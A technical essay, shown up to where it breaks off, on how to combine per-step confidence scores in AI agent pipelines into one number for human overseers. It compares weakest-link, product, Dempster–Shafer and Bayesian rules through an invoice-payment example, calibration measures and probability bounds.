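# Combining Confidence Across the Steps of an AI Pipeline: Weakest-Link and Probabilistic Rules

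## What a single confidence number for a multi-step decision has to express

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, querying databases and running calculations, and uses the results to choose its next action. The full sequence of actions on one task is a trajectory. Each uncertain input to the final decision is a step, whether it is a tool call, a document or an inference. Many agents give each step a confidence, a number from 0 to 1, which they either state directly or derive from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. An overseer is the person or body that approves, checks or stops the final decision. An overseer who handles a few hundred decisions a day wants a single confidence number for each.

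Four main methods can combine several confidence numbers into one. The weakest-link rule reports the lowest step confidence. The product rule multiplies the step confidences. Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, combines pieces of evidence while leaving some weight on "unknown". Bayesian updating treats each tool's output as evidence that changes the odds of a claim. These methods can give very different results on the same inputs. To determine which result is right, one must also know whether the inputs all have to be right or support the same claim, and whether their errors tend to occur together.

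Take an agent in a company's accounts department that decides whether to pay an invoice. It needs four things right:

- the amount, which it reads from a scan (confidence 0.95);
- the supplier match, meaning that the sender really is the supplier in the company's records (0.90);
- the contract terms, meaning that the contract allows this charge (0.80);
- the arithmetic (0.99).

Suppose the company pays invoices automatically when confidence is 0.75 or above and sends the rest to a person. The weakest-link rule gives this invoice 0.80, so the company pays it automatically, while the product rule gives it 0.677, so a person reviews it first.

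The overseer wants the probability that the payment is right, which means the probability that all four steps are right. Existing approaches, as *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out, typically take their confidence from the agent's final action alone. If the arithmetic comes last, the invoice gets 0.99, which reflects only the easiest part of the job. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three summaries of a trajectory: the last confidence, the lowest and the average. For the invoice, these are 0.99, 0.80 and 0.91. The same paper observes that one failed step often invalidates the whole trajectory however confident the other steps were, which is a reason to distrust the average.

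*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that the confidence at each step should be the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, given everything so far, rather than the probability that the step is correct. Long tasks have many valid solution paths, so whether a particular step was correct often has no clear answer. This reasoning seems right for an agent that browses the web or writes software, but it is weaker for the invoice, where the amount read from the scan is either right or wrong. An agent with a good running estimate of eventual success would also have no need to combine step confidences. Combination rules matter when each step can be right or wrong on its own and the confidences come from separate components, as in many document-processing systems.

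### Required steps and corroborating sources

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce warned philosophers against arguing in chains, where one weak link can break the whole argument. He wanted arguments to be like cables, whose fibres can be very slender if they are numerous and closely connected. Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable* uses this contrast as a guide to Peirce's theory of inquiry, and the contrast also fits AI pipelines well.

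The four parts of the invoice decision form a chain of required steps, so if any one of them is wrong, the payment is wrong. A cable is made of corroborating sources, which are separate inputs that bear on the same claim. For example, two tools might each check whether the supplier is genuine, one against a company register and the other against bank records, and each return "this supplier is genuine" with confidence 0.8. The supplier can still be genuine even if one of the tools is mistaken.

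Adding a required step can only lower the chance of success or leave it unchanged, while adding a source that agrees should normally raise confidence in the claim. Both cases can produce the same list of confidences, such as "0.8, 0.8", so a formula that uses only the list cannot be right for both. The same distinction arises in legal theory, where a plaintiff may have to prove several separate elements of a case, and several witnesses may testify to one element. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, treat conjunction and corroboration as distinct problems for assigning probabilities to legal proof.

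An input is required if the decision must be wrong whenever that input is wrong. Real pipelines mix required steps with corroborating sources. For example, the 0.90 for the supplier match might itself come from several tools. Those tools would then be corroborating sources for the match, and the match would be a required step for the payment.

Retries complicate the test a little. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) assume for their results about required steps that nothing later in the trajectory can repair a failed step. An agent that notices a mismatch in the totals and rereads the scan breaks that assumption, because the payment can still be correct after the first misreading. Each confidence in the invoice example should therefore refer to the value the agent finally uses.

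### What makes a confidence number good

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that 80% of claims given a confidence of 0.8 are true. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Overconfidence means that the stated confidence is higher than the actual success rate.

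The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to the number of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. A lower ECE is better. Pavlovic works through an example with nine predictions, each classifying a picture as cat, dog or toad, grouped into five bins. The top bin holds three predictions with an average confidence of 0.87. Two of the three are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The other two occupied bins have gaps of 0.06 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.104.

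ECE is sensitive to how answers are binned. With ten bins, the same nine answers give an ECE of 0.18, or 0.24 if the single answer at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above instead of the bin below. Nine answers is a very small sample, but this sensitivity is a well-known criticism of ECE on real data too. ECE also ignores direction, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, so a nonzero value can mix overconfidence in some bins with underconfidence in others. The difference matters to an overseer worried about wrongful payments.

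The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and again lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration. Resolution is the credit for separating cases that turn out well from those that turn out badly. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which no forecaster can change.

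AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

Good ranking and good calibration can come apart completely. Imagine 100 payments of which 80 are correct, and three ways of scoring them (the ECE uses one bin for each distinct score):

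| How the payments score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for every correct payment, 0.90 for every wrong one | 0.19 | 0.162 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 for every payment | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for 80 payments (76 correct), 0.20 for the other 20 (4 correct) | 0 | 0.070 | 0.875 |

The 0.99/0.90 score ranks payments perfectly but is badly calibrated, since every payment it marks 0.90 is wrong. An overseer who took 0.90 at face value would lose money on each of those payments, but one with a record of past outcomes could set the cut-off at 0.95 and make no mistakes. The constant 0.80 is calibrated and has almost the same Brier score, but it is useless even with a record of past outcomes, because it contains no information about which payments to check.

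A constant score can mislead an evaluation because it can be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people estimate the probability that a cell is a blast cell, and half of the cells are. Someone who answers 50% every time has perfect reliability but a resolution of 0, where the best possible resolution is 0.25. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on a finite sample, always predicting the base rate gets an equal or lower calibration error than honest, informative forecasts under every calibration measure known when the paper appeared. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) also notes that calibration alone is easy to achieve. If a forecaster repeats the average of $N$ past outcomes, the expected squared calibration error is at most $1/(4N)$, or 0.00025 after a thousand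 outcomes. A low ECE for a combination rule therefore means little without its Brier score or AUROC.

### How far the step confidences pin down the answer

Even if the four invoice confidences are true probabilities, they do not determine the probability that all four steps are right. That probability also depends on the dependence between steps, meaning their tendency to fail on the same invoices or on different ones. The four numbers determine only a range for it, and the ends of that range are named after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding.

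The upper end takes one line. Whenever all the steps succeed, the least likely step succeeds too, so the chance of complete success cannot exceed the lowest probability on the list. For the lower end, consider failures. Step $i$ fails with probability $1 - p_i$. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of these failure probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives $p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)$, and since no probability is negative:

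$$\max\big(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\big) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps succeed}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

The four invoice confidences add up to 3.64, and subtracting 3 gives the lower end of the range, 0.64. The upper end is the lowest confidence, 0.80. Either end is possible in a batch of 100 invoices where 5 have the wrong amount, 10 the wrong supplier, 20 the wrong contract terms and 1 wrong arithmetic. If no invoice has two faults, 36 are bad and 64 are good. If all the other faults fall on the 20 invoices with wrong contract terms, 80 are good. If the faults are independent, the probability that an invoice is good is the product of the confidences, 0.677, which is nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

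The average, 0.91, is above the range. If 20 of every 100 invoices have the wrong contract terms, at most 80 can be good, however the other faults are distributed. An average is never below the lowest number in it, so when every step is required, the average is always at or above the ceiling.

Lin and colleagues use two steps that depend on the same coin toss to show the highest and lowest rates at which both can succeed. If both steps succeed on heads, the pair succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step in both cases, but the product is 0.25 in both, so calibrating the steps does not ensure that the combined confidence is calibrated.

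With small probabilities, the range can be enormous relative to the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) recounts the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied the supposed frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a beard (1 in 10), a moustache (1 in 4) and an interracial couple in a car (1 in 1,000), and arrived at 1 in 12 million. The frequencies had no reliable source. The jury convicted, and the Supreme Court of California later reversed the verdict, partly because features such as beards and moustaches tend to go together. Without the assumption of independence, the same six frequencies imply only that at most 1 couple in 1,000 fits the description, a ceiling 12,000 times the mathematician's result.

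For an overseer who fears a bad approval, the lower end is the useful one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply it under the name "sum of doubts" to safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe to deploy. They took a fragment with seven components, all required, and asked how sure one must be of each to reach 95% overall. The answer is about 99.3%, by the lower bound and by the product alike, since the two nearly coincide when every doubt is small. With their less flattering illustrative figures for the same fragment, the product was 0.2 and the lower bound was 0. (Barrett and colleagues write that the sum of doubts is exact when the failures are independent. It is exact when no two failures ever coincide; independent failures overlap now and then.)

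Logicians derived the lower bound in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with proving that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Ernest Adams refined this theorem to give less weight to premises that have a back-up. The uncertainty of an essential premise counts in full, but if either of two premises would be enough, the uncertainty of each counts half.

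In the invoice example, that refinement gives different results for the two structures. Suppose the agent finds a second document about the contract terms, also at 0.80. If the payment needs both documents to be right, the guaranteed minimum drops from 0.64 to 0.44. If either document is enough to establish the terms, each document's doubt of 0.20 counts half, and the minimum stays at 0.64. The second document doesn't raise the minimum because, in the worst case, both documents are wrong on the same invoices.

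All of this assumes that the step confidences can be treated as probabilities, but language models often judge their own steps poorly. If the 0.80 for the contract terms should have been 0.60, confidence in the payment can be at most 0.60.

Dependence matters just as much for the two tools. If both query the same register, the second answer repeats the first and confidence should stay at 0.80. If their errors are independent, confidence should go up. The table below gives the results of the four rules for both structures. It assumes independent errors wherever a rule needs an assumption about dependence, and even starting odds for the two-tool Bayesian figure. The Dempster–Shafer entries are beliefs, that theory's term for the lower support for a claim. The columns are not interchangeable. If an engineer treated the four invoice confidences as four witnesses to one claim, Bayesian updating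 or Dempster–Shafer combination would give more than 0.9999 for a payment whose chance of being right cannot exceed 0.80.

| Rule | Invoice: four required steps | Two tools, one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.677 | 0.64 |
| Dempster–Shafer (belief) | 0.677 | 0.96 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.677 | 0.94 |

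## The weakest-link rule: reporting the lowest confidence

The weakest-link rule gives the invoice a confidence of 0.80 because the contract terms are the least certain of its four required steps. A company can read that number as an estimate that about 80% of such payments will be right, or as a ceiling, meaning that at most 80% will be. The arguments for the rule mostly support reading it as a ceiling, but an overseer who sees "confidence 0.80" on a screen will probably read it as an estimate.

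### MYCIN and joined conditions

MYCIN was an early AI system that used the weakest-link rule. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed it in the 1970s to diagnose and treat meningitis and blood infections. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules supplied by specialists. Physicians gave each rule a weight for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. The designers first tried to treat these weights as probabilities but gradually gave up a purely probabilistic reading, as their later account, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, describes. They used the certainty-factor model instead, which, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

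MYCIN took the minimum only when a conclusion needed several things to be true at once. When two pieces of evidence supported the same hypothesis, with strengths $a$ and $b$, the combined strength was $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, so two pieces at 0.8 gave 0.96. When evidence supported an intermediate conclusion that supported a final one, MYCIN multiplied the strengths. Suppose the invoice agent had the MYCIN-style rule "if the amount, supplier, terms and arithmetic are right, pay", with a weight of 0.9. The minimum of the four conditions would be 0.80, multiplying by the weight would reduce it to 0.72, and the invoice would go to a person.

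In 1976, Adams objected in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that the minimum depends on strong, unstated assumptions about how the hypotheses relate. Two mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot both be true, yet the minimum can still give a high score to both being true.

Adams also showed that a certainty factor can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, because for favourable evidence the certainty factor measures the share of the initial doubt that the evidence removes. The evidence removes half the doubt about the first hypothesis, from 0.2 to 0.1, and three quarters of the doubt about the second, from 0.8 to 0.2. An overseer who wants to know how likely a payment is to be right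 needs the probability instead.

MYCIN performed well despite this. Adams thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and doubted that the model would do as well in many other fields. That doubt probably applies to AI agents whose trajectories have dozens of steps. Shortliffe himself later moved towards probability. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman set out the model's limitations and recommended belief networks, which use probability theory and explicitly represent the dependence between variables.

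### Why a degree of necessity is not a probability

Possibilistic logic, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed from the 1980s, gives the minimum a firmer foundation. It assigns every possible state of affairs a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the state would be no surprise at all. The possibility $\Pi$ of a claim is the possibility of the least surprising state in which the claim is true. The necessity $N$ of a claim measures how surprising it would be for the claim to be false:

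$$N(p) = 1 - \Pi(\text{not } p)$$

Suppose that wrong contract terms have a possibility of 0.20, a wrong supplier 0.10, a wrong amount 0.05 and wrong arithmetic 0.01. The payment is wrong in any of these cases. The least surprising of them has a possibility of 0.20, so the necessity of a correct payment is 0.80. The same reasoning works for any two claims, because "p and q" is false wherever either claim is false:

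$$N(p \text{ and } q) = \min\big(N(p),\, N(q)\big)$$

The other three ways to go wrong make no difference to the result, because necessity depends only on the most plausible failure. A probability would have to include them, since every invoice with the wrong supplier and the right contract terms adds one more bad payment to the total.

The two scales also treat ignorance differently. If the probability that a claim is false is 0, the claim is certainly true. *Automated Reasoning Using Possibilistic Logic (2013)* points out that in possibilistic logic, having no certainty that a claim is false is different from being certain that it is true. If the agent has never seen the contract, "the contract allows this charge" and "the contract forbids this charge" can both have a necessity of 0, whereas their probabilities would have to add up to 1.

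Within this theory, the minimum is correct. Dubois and Prade's 2025 survey of forty years of possibilistic logic uses the name "weakest link resolution" for the inference rule, which gives a conclusion the lowest necessity among the formulas used to derive it. But an AI agent's step confidences are seldom degrees of necessity. A confidence of 0.80 for the contract terms is usually the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, even if the number is labeled a necessity.

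### Pollock's bridge engineer

The philosopher John Pollock arrived at the minimum rule by thinking about how people argue. He studied defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable when someone drew it. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or the weakest reason connecting its premises to the conclusion, whichever is weaker.

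Pollock argues that deduction must carry justification from premises to conclusion without loss, however many premises there are. An engineer designing a bridge will use 100 independent measurements to calculate the size of a girder. If each measurement has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is only 0.37, so on a probabilistic view the engineer could not be justified in believing the result. To extend his claim to defeasible reasoning, Pollock rewrites each uncertain inference from P to Q as a premise, "if P then Q", with the same strength as the inference. Every other step is then deductive, so the minimum rule applies to the whole argument.

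The engineer's behaviour also fits the probabilistic view, so the example supports this argument less than it seems to. If each of a hundred measurements had an independent 1% chance of being wrong enough to bring down the bridge, 63% of such bridges would fall down, and an engineer who believed that would not use the measurements. Real measurements have small errors that a safety margin can absorb, so the chance that any one of them brings down the bridge is far below 1%. If the confidence in each measurement is 0.9999, multiplying all hundred gives 0.99.

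Pollock could answer that justification concerns what a person is entitled to believe, not how often such beliefs turn out true. His degrees of justification run from zero to infinity, which fits that reading. But then an overseer can't use them to estimate how many payments will be right.

Pollock's own lottery example shows another difficulty. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing. If an agent takes the minimum over all million claims that "this ticket will lose", it assigns 0.999999 to "every ticket will lose", which is certainly false. Pollock's full theory avoids this result. Because one ticket must win, the claims conflict, and he counts them all as defeated. A pipeline that uses only the minimum lacks this protection, because it leaves out the part of his theory that handles conflicting arguments.

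### A version for language models

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, use the rule as the basis for a system that runs alongside a language model. The model proposes claims, and the system records the evidence for each and calculates a reliability score. The design follows Peirce's division of inference into abduction (proposing an explanation), deduction (checking what follows from it) and induction (testing it against observations). Peirce warned against reasoning in chains, however, so he is an unexpected source for a system that uses a weakest-link rule.

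A claim's kind of support limits its score twice, once by the stage of inference it has passed and once by how formal the evidence is:

| Limit | Level | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of inference | Conjecture: someone has proposed the claim | 0.35 |
| | Substantiated: it fits what is already established | 0.75 |
| | Corroborated: it has passed an empirical test | 1.00 |
| Formality of evidence | Informal, such as anecdote or authority | 0.70 |
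| | Structured, such as a written comparison of options | 0.85 |
| | Empirical, such as a benchmark | 0.95 |
| | Formal, such as a machine-checked proof | 0.99 |

The score, which Gilda and Gilda call effective reliability, is the lowest of everything that bears on the claim:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = \min\Big(\min_i R(e_i),\;\; \min_j \max\big(0,\, R_{\text{eff}}(d_j) - c_j\big),\;\; C_{\text{stage}},\;\; C_{\text{formality}}\Big)$$

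The first term is the lowest score among the pieces of evidence $e_i$, after adjusting each score for the evidence's age and how it was verified. Evidence keeps 60% of its score if the model only reports it, 85% if it has a script attached, 95% if it was externally reviewed, and 100% if it comes from a check that someone has run and verified. The second term covers earlier claims $d_j$ that the new one depends on. The penalty $c_j$ is 0 if the earlier claim comes from the same context, 0.1 if the context is similar, and 0.4 if it is different. The last two terms are the caps.

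In the invoice example, these settings affect the score more than the step confidences do. Suppose the agent has run and verified all four checks, the evidence is structured, and the payment fits the company's records but has passed no empirical test. The lowest step confidence is 0.80 and the caps are 0.75 and 0.85, so the score is 0.75. That exactly meets the company's threshold, so the company pays automatically. Any confidence in the contract terms from 0.75 to 1 would give the same score. If the 0.80 for the contract terms is only self-reported by the model, it shrinks to 0.48 and a person reviews the invoice.

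Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that the caps are configurable defaults that they have not calibrated against outcomes. They tested 100 properties and ran 16 further stress tests, with more than 100,000 generated cases. These tests show that the software follows its specification, but they cannot show whether claims scored 0.75 are true 75% of the time. Gilda and Gilda also tried the system with GPT-4o on machine-learning engineering tasks and report fewer execution errors, but they describe the results as preliminary and leave logical reasoning benchmarks to future work.

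A minimum can easily mix quantities that measure different things, as one proposed cap shows. Anthropic found in 2025 that the written reasoning of two models was faithful 25% and 39% of the time, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. Gilda and Gilda take the minimum of 0.85 and 0.39 and propose 0.39 as the effective cap on evidence that a language model generates. But a model can give a correct answer and misdescribe how it got there, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of its answers that are true.

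### Does the algebra single out the minimum?

Gilda and Gilda defend the minimum with possibilistic logic, a set of conditions, a uniqueness theorem and an experiment, and find the agreement of these four lines "difficult to dismiss as coincidence". Possibilistic logic supports the rule only for degrees of necessity. Their conditions are meant to apply more widely, to any rule that combines reliability scores:

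- A single premise keeps its own score (they name this idempotence).
- The order of the premises makes no difference.
- A change to one premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it.
- The result is never above the lowest score.
- Raising a premise's score never lowers the result.

The minimum meets all five. The theorem that is supposed to single it out concerns t-norms (triangular norms), which are graded versions of the word "and". A t-norm $T$ combines two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. The order and grouping of the inputs make no difference, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining any $x$ with 1 gives $x$. A t-norm is idempotent if combining any value with itself returns that value, so $T(x,x) = x$ for every $x$.

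The minimum is the only idempotent t-norm, and the proof is short. Take any $x \le y$. Then:

$$x = T(x,x) \;\le\; T(x,y) \;\le\; T(x,1) = x$$

The first equality is idempotence. The two inequalities hold because raising the second input, from $x$ to $y$ and then from $y$ to 1, cannot lower the result. The last equality is part of the definition of a t-norm. Since $T(x,y)$ is at least $x$ and at most $x$, it must equal $x$, the smaller input. Gilda and Gilda state the theorem for continuous t-norms, but the proof does not need continuity.

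The theorem is correct, but its idempotence condition differs from the one listed. The listed condition requires only that a single premise's confidence stay unchanged, which is true of almost any sensible rule. The product rule meets this condition and the other four. So do the "sum of doubts", which is the lower end of the Fréchet–Hoeffding range, and a useless rule that gives 0 whenever there are two or more premises.

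| Rule | Keeps a single score | Never above the lowest | Result for 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | 0.80 |
| Product | yes | yes | 0.64 |
| Sum of doubts | yes | yes | 0.60 |
| Zero for two or more premises | yes | yes | 0 |
| Mean | yes | no | 0.80 |

The mean is idempotent but fails the weakest-link condition, though Gilda and Gilda write that it fails both. It is idempotent in either sense, because the mean of one number is that number and the mean of $x$ and $x$ is $x$. It isn't a t-norm, because the mean of $x$ and 1 is above $x$ unless $x$ is 1. Their complaint that the mean makes three weak premises at 0.4 look as good as one controlled experiment at 0.4 also applies to the minimum, which is 0.4 in both cases.

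The minimum is the only rule left if we add a stronger condition, that combining two different premises with the same score returns that score. This is reasonable if the agent has listed the same fact twice, and right if the two steps always fail on the same invoices. But if they fail independently, two required steps at 0.8 both succeed only 64% of the time, so a rule that returns 0.80 is wrong. The stronger condition therefore assumes a particular dependence between the steps, and a combination rule has to get that dependence right.

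Adams's objection to MYCIN also applies to the paper's contradiction example. In the example, a system relies on a premise with confidence 0.9 for one answer and on a contradictory premise with confidence 0.3 for another. Gilda and Gilda assign at most 0.3 to any conclusion that needs both premises and treat the low score as a warning. It is a better warning than the average of 0.6, but contradictory premises can't both be true, so the correct value is 0. If both premises had scored 0.9, the minimum would have been 0.9 and there would have been no warning.

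A two-tier version of the system deals with corroboration. Gilda and Gilda admit that taking a single minimum across mixed evidence is "epistemically unsound", since a test that code must pass is different from several measurements that support each other. The first tier therefore groups evidence by role, combining required tests by the minimum, performance measurements by a cautious weighted average, and quality reviews by the probabilistic sum, $a + b - ab$. The second tier takes the minimum across the groups.

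This design is sensible and close to MYCIN's, whose formula for combining two pieces of evidence is the probabilistic sum in another form. But Gilda and Gilda are wrong to justify it by saying that the weakest-link condition still holds because every rule within a group is a t-norm. The probabilistic sum of two reviews at 0.8 is 0.96, and a t-norm can never give a result above its lowest input. The condition holds between groups but fails within them, as it should when the reviews corroborate each other. The future rule Gilda and Gilda hope for, which would meet all five conditions and still let independent evidence accumulate, is impossible because any result above the lowest score breaks the fourth condition.

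### What the cited experiment measured

Gilda and Gilda cite *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) as empirical evidence that a language model's reasoning is no more reliable than its weakest step. The title suggests this, but the paper instead presents REVEAL, a dataset for testing verifiers, which are programs that check a model's reasoning.

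The main part of REVEAL contains 1,002 answers that three language models gave to 704 questions, with 3,360 reasoning steps in total. Five annotators marked whether each step was relevant, whether Wikipedia passages supported its factual content, and whether it followed logically from the steps before it. Jacovi and colleagues define a chain as correct if every step is correct. They adopt this definition at the start, so the data could not have confirmed or refuted it.

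REVEAL's labels also could not have been evidence for the minimum over the other rules. Each step is labelled either correct or incorrect, which amounts to a score of 1 or 0. With only those scores, the minimum, the product and the sum of doubts always give the same answer. The rules differ only on values in between, and REVEAL has no step confidences to combine.

The overall figures do allow a rough comparison, and it goes against the minimum as an estimate. The passages fully supported 43.8% of the factual steps, and an answer had about two such steps on average. If support for one step were independent of support for another, about 19% of answers would have full support throughout. If the minimum were the right estimate, the share would be about 44%. The actual share was 22.7%. Answers vary in length and some kinds of question are harder to support than others, so this is only an indication.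 (Lack of support also doesn't mean that a step was false. When Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps, 19 were false.)

REVEAL provides better evidence for a related practice, checking steps one at a time and rejecting the chain if any step fails. Jacovi and colleagues compared this with asking a model for one verdict on the whole chain. They scored both methods by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect chains and has a maximum of 100. Checking each step raised the score from 61.9 to 76.4 for Google's PaLM 2 and from 35.6 to 71.9 for OpenAI's GPT-3. Those models are now very old, and newer ones may not need step-by-step checking. The result still supports examining every step, but it doesn't show how to combine the resulting confidences.

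Jacovi and colleagues also note that an answer can be correct even if the reasoning behind it is not. In REVEAL, one bad step makes the whole justification unsound, even if the final answer is correct. The weakest step therefore limits how often the whole chain is sound. It also limits how often the answer is right, but only when the answer cannot be right unless that step is, as with the amount on an invoice.

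### When the minimum is right, and how wrong it can be

For required steps, the minimum is the true probability of success if and only if no other step fails unless the weakest one does. Something like this can happen when all the difficulty comes from one source. Suppose an agent reads every field from the same scan, and the contract number is in the smallest print. As the scan gets worse, the contract number becomes unreadable first, so the agent's chance of reading every field equals its chance of reading the contract number.

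In most pipelines, steps also fail for separate reasons. The error then grows with the number of steps, because adding a step at the same confidence lowers the true success rate but not the minimum. The table shows the true success rate for pipelines whose steps each succeed 90% of the time.

| Required steps at 0.9 | Minimum | True rate if failures are independent | True rate if failures coincide as little as possible |
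|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 |

If the ten steps fail independently, an overseer who sees 0.90 and expects one invoice in ten to fail will find that about two in three do. The last row is zero because each of the ten steps fails on a different tenth of the invoices, so every invoice has one fault.

The minimum remains a valid ceiling in every row, as long as the step confidences are correct. If they are noisy, the minimum is likely to be too low, because the rule selects the lowest number, which is often an underestimate. Suppose that ten steps each have a true success rate of 0.9, and that the model reports 0.8 or 1.0 for each at random, with equal probability. The reports are right on average, but at least one of them is 0.8 in 1,023 trajectories out of 1,024. If the steps always fail together, the true rate for the whole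 trajectory is 0.9, so a ceiling of 0.8 is too low. If they fail independently, the minimum is overconfident, and the noise makes it less so, especially on longer trajectories. A minimum that looks fairly well calibrated on real data may therefore be the result of noise lowering a number that would otherwise be too high.

The ceiling also fails for corroborating sources, because the two independent tools that each give the supplier a 0.8 probability of being genuine together justify 0.94. If a third independent tool agrees with confidence 0.55, its answer is weak supporting evidence, so the probability should rise slightly. The minimum instead drops from 0.8 to 0.55. An agent under this rule can therefore report higher confidence by ignoring weak evidence in its favour.

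Pollock also departs from the minimum here, assigning a conclusion with two separate arguments the strength of the better one. This would give the supplier 0.80 whether or not the third tool is consulted. He discusses two people, Brown and Smith, who both report that a president has been assassinated, and argues that whether their agreement makes the report more credible depends on the community. Agreement counts in favour of the report if speakers there make their assertions independently, but against it if they tend to back each other up only when they are lying. The report's credibility therefore depends on how often a claim is true when two such people both assert it, which no fixed formula can calculate from the reliability of each speaker. This is a good argument against automatically raising confidence when sources agree, but it is equally good against always taking the higher number.

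### What the rule can do without probabilities

The best defense of the minimum is that it needs little information. To find the lowest confidence, a developer only has to rank the confidences, so even labels such as "sure", "fairly sure" and "doubtful" are enough. Multiplication requires meaningful numbers and some view about how the steps depend on one another, and a developer with a new pipeline may have neither.

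The minimum is useful when a model's confidences are distorted but in the right order, because any correction that preserves their order also preserves the minimum's ranking. Take two invoices with two required steps each, one with confidences of 0.90 and 0.60 and the other with 0.75 and 0.75. The product ranks the second invoice slightly higher, at 0.56 against 0.54. Suppose the company then finds that steps marked 0.90 succeed 95% of the time and steps marked 0.75 only 65%, while 0.60 is accurate. The corrected products are 0.57 for the first invoice and 0.42 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The minimum ranks the second invoice higher both before and after the correction. However, if the two steps fail independently, that ranking is wrong, because the corrected product is the true success rate and the first invoice is the safer one to pay.

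The reply also depends on the confidences sharing a scale. If a text-recognition program gives nearly everything a confidence above 0.95 and a language model rarely goes above 0.85, the lowest confidence will nearly always be the language model's, even if the text recognition makes more mistakes. The company would need outcome data to put the two sets of scores on a common scale, and with that data it could estimate probabilities directly.

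Another drawback is that the minimum ignores every step except the weakest. An invoice with one step at 0.80 and three at 0.99 gets the same score as an invoice with four steps at 0.80. If failures are independent, the first invoice is paid correctly 78% of the time and the second 41%. An overseer with time to check only one would want to know which is more likely to be wrong.

Even so, the ceiling is enough for some decisions. If the company wants at least a 75% chance that a payment is right, and the confidence in any required step is correctly 0.70, the payment falls short however the steps are related, and it should go to a person. But a minimum above 0.75 is not enough to justify paying automatically. With a minimum of 0.80, the success rate for this invoice could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.80.

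## The product rule and what dependence between steps does to it

The true success rate for the invoice lies between 0.64 and 0.80, and the product rule puts it at 0.677. The rule gets there by taking an exact law of probability, the chain rule, and changing its inputs:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) = P(S_1)\times P(S_2 \mid S_1)\times \dots \times P(S_n \mid S_1,\dots,S_{n-1})$$

Here $S_k$ means that step $k$ succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is a step's success rate on the trajectories where every earlier step has succeeded. The chain rule holds no matter how the steps depend on one another. The product rule instead multiplies the steps' overall success rates, $P(S_k)$, which also count trajectories where an earlier step failed.

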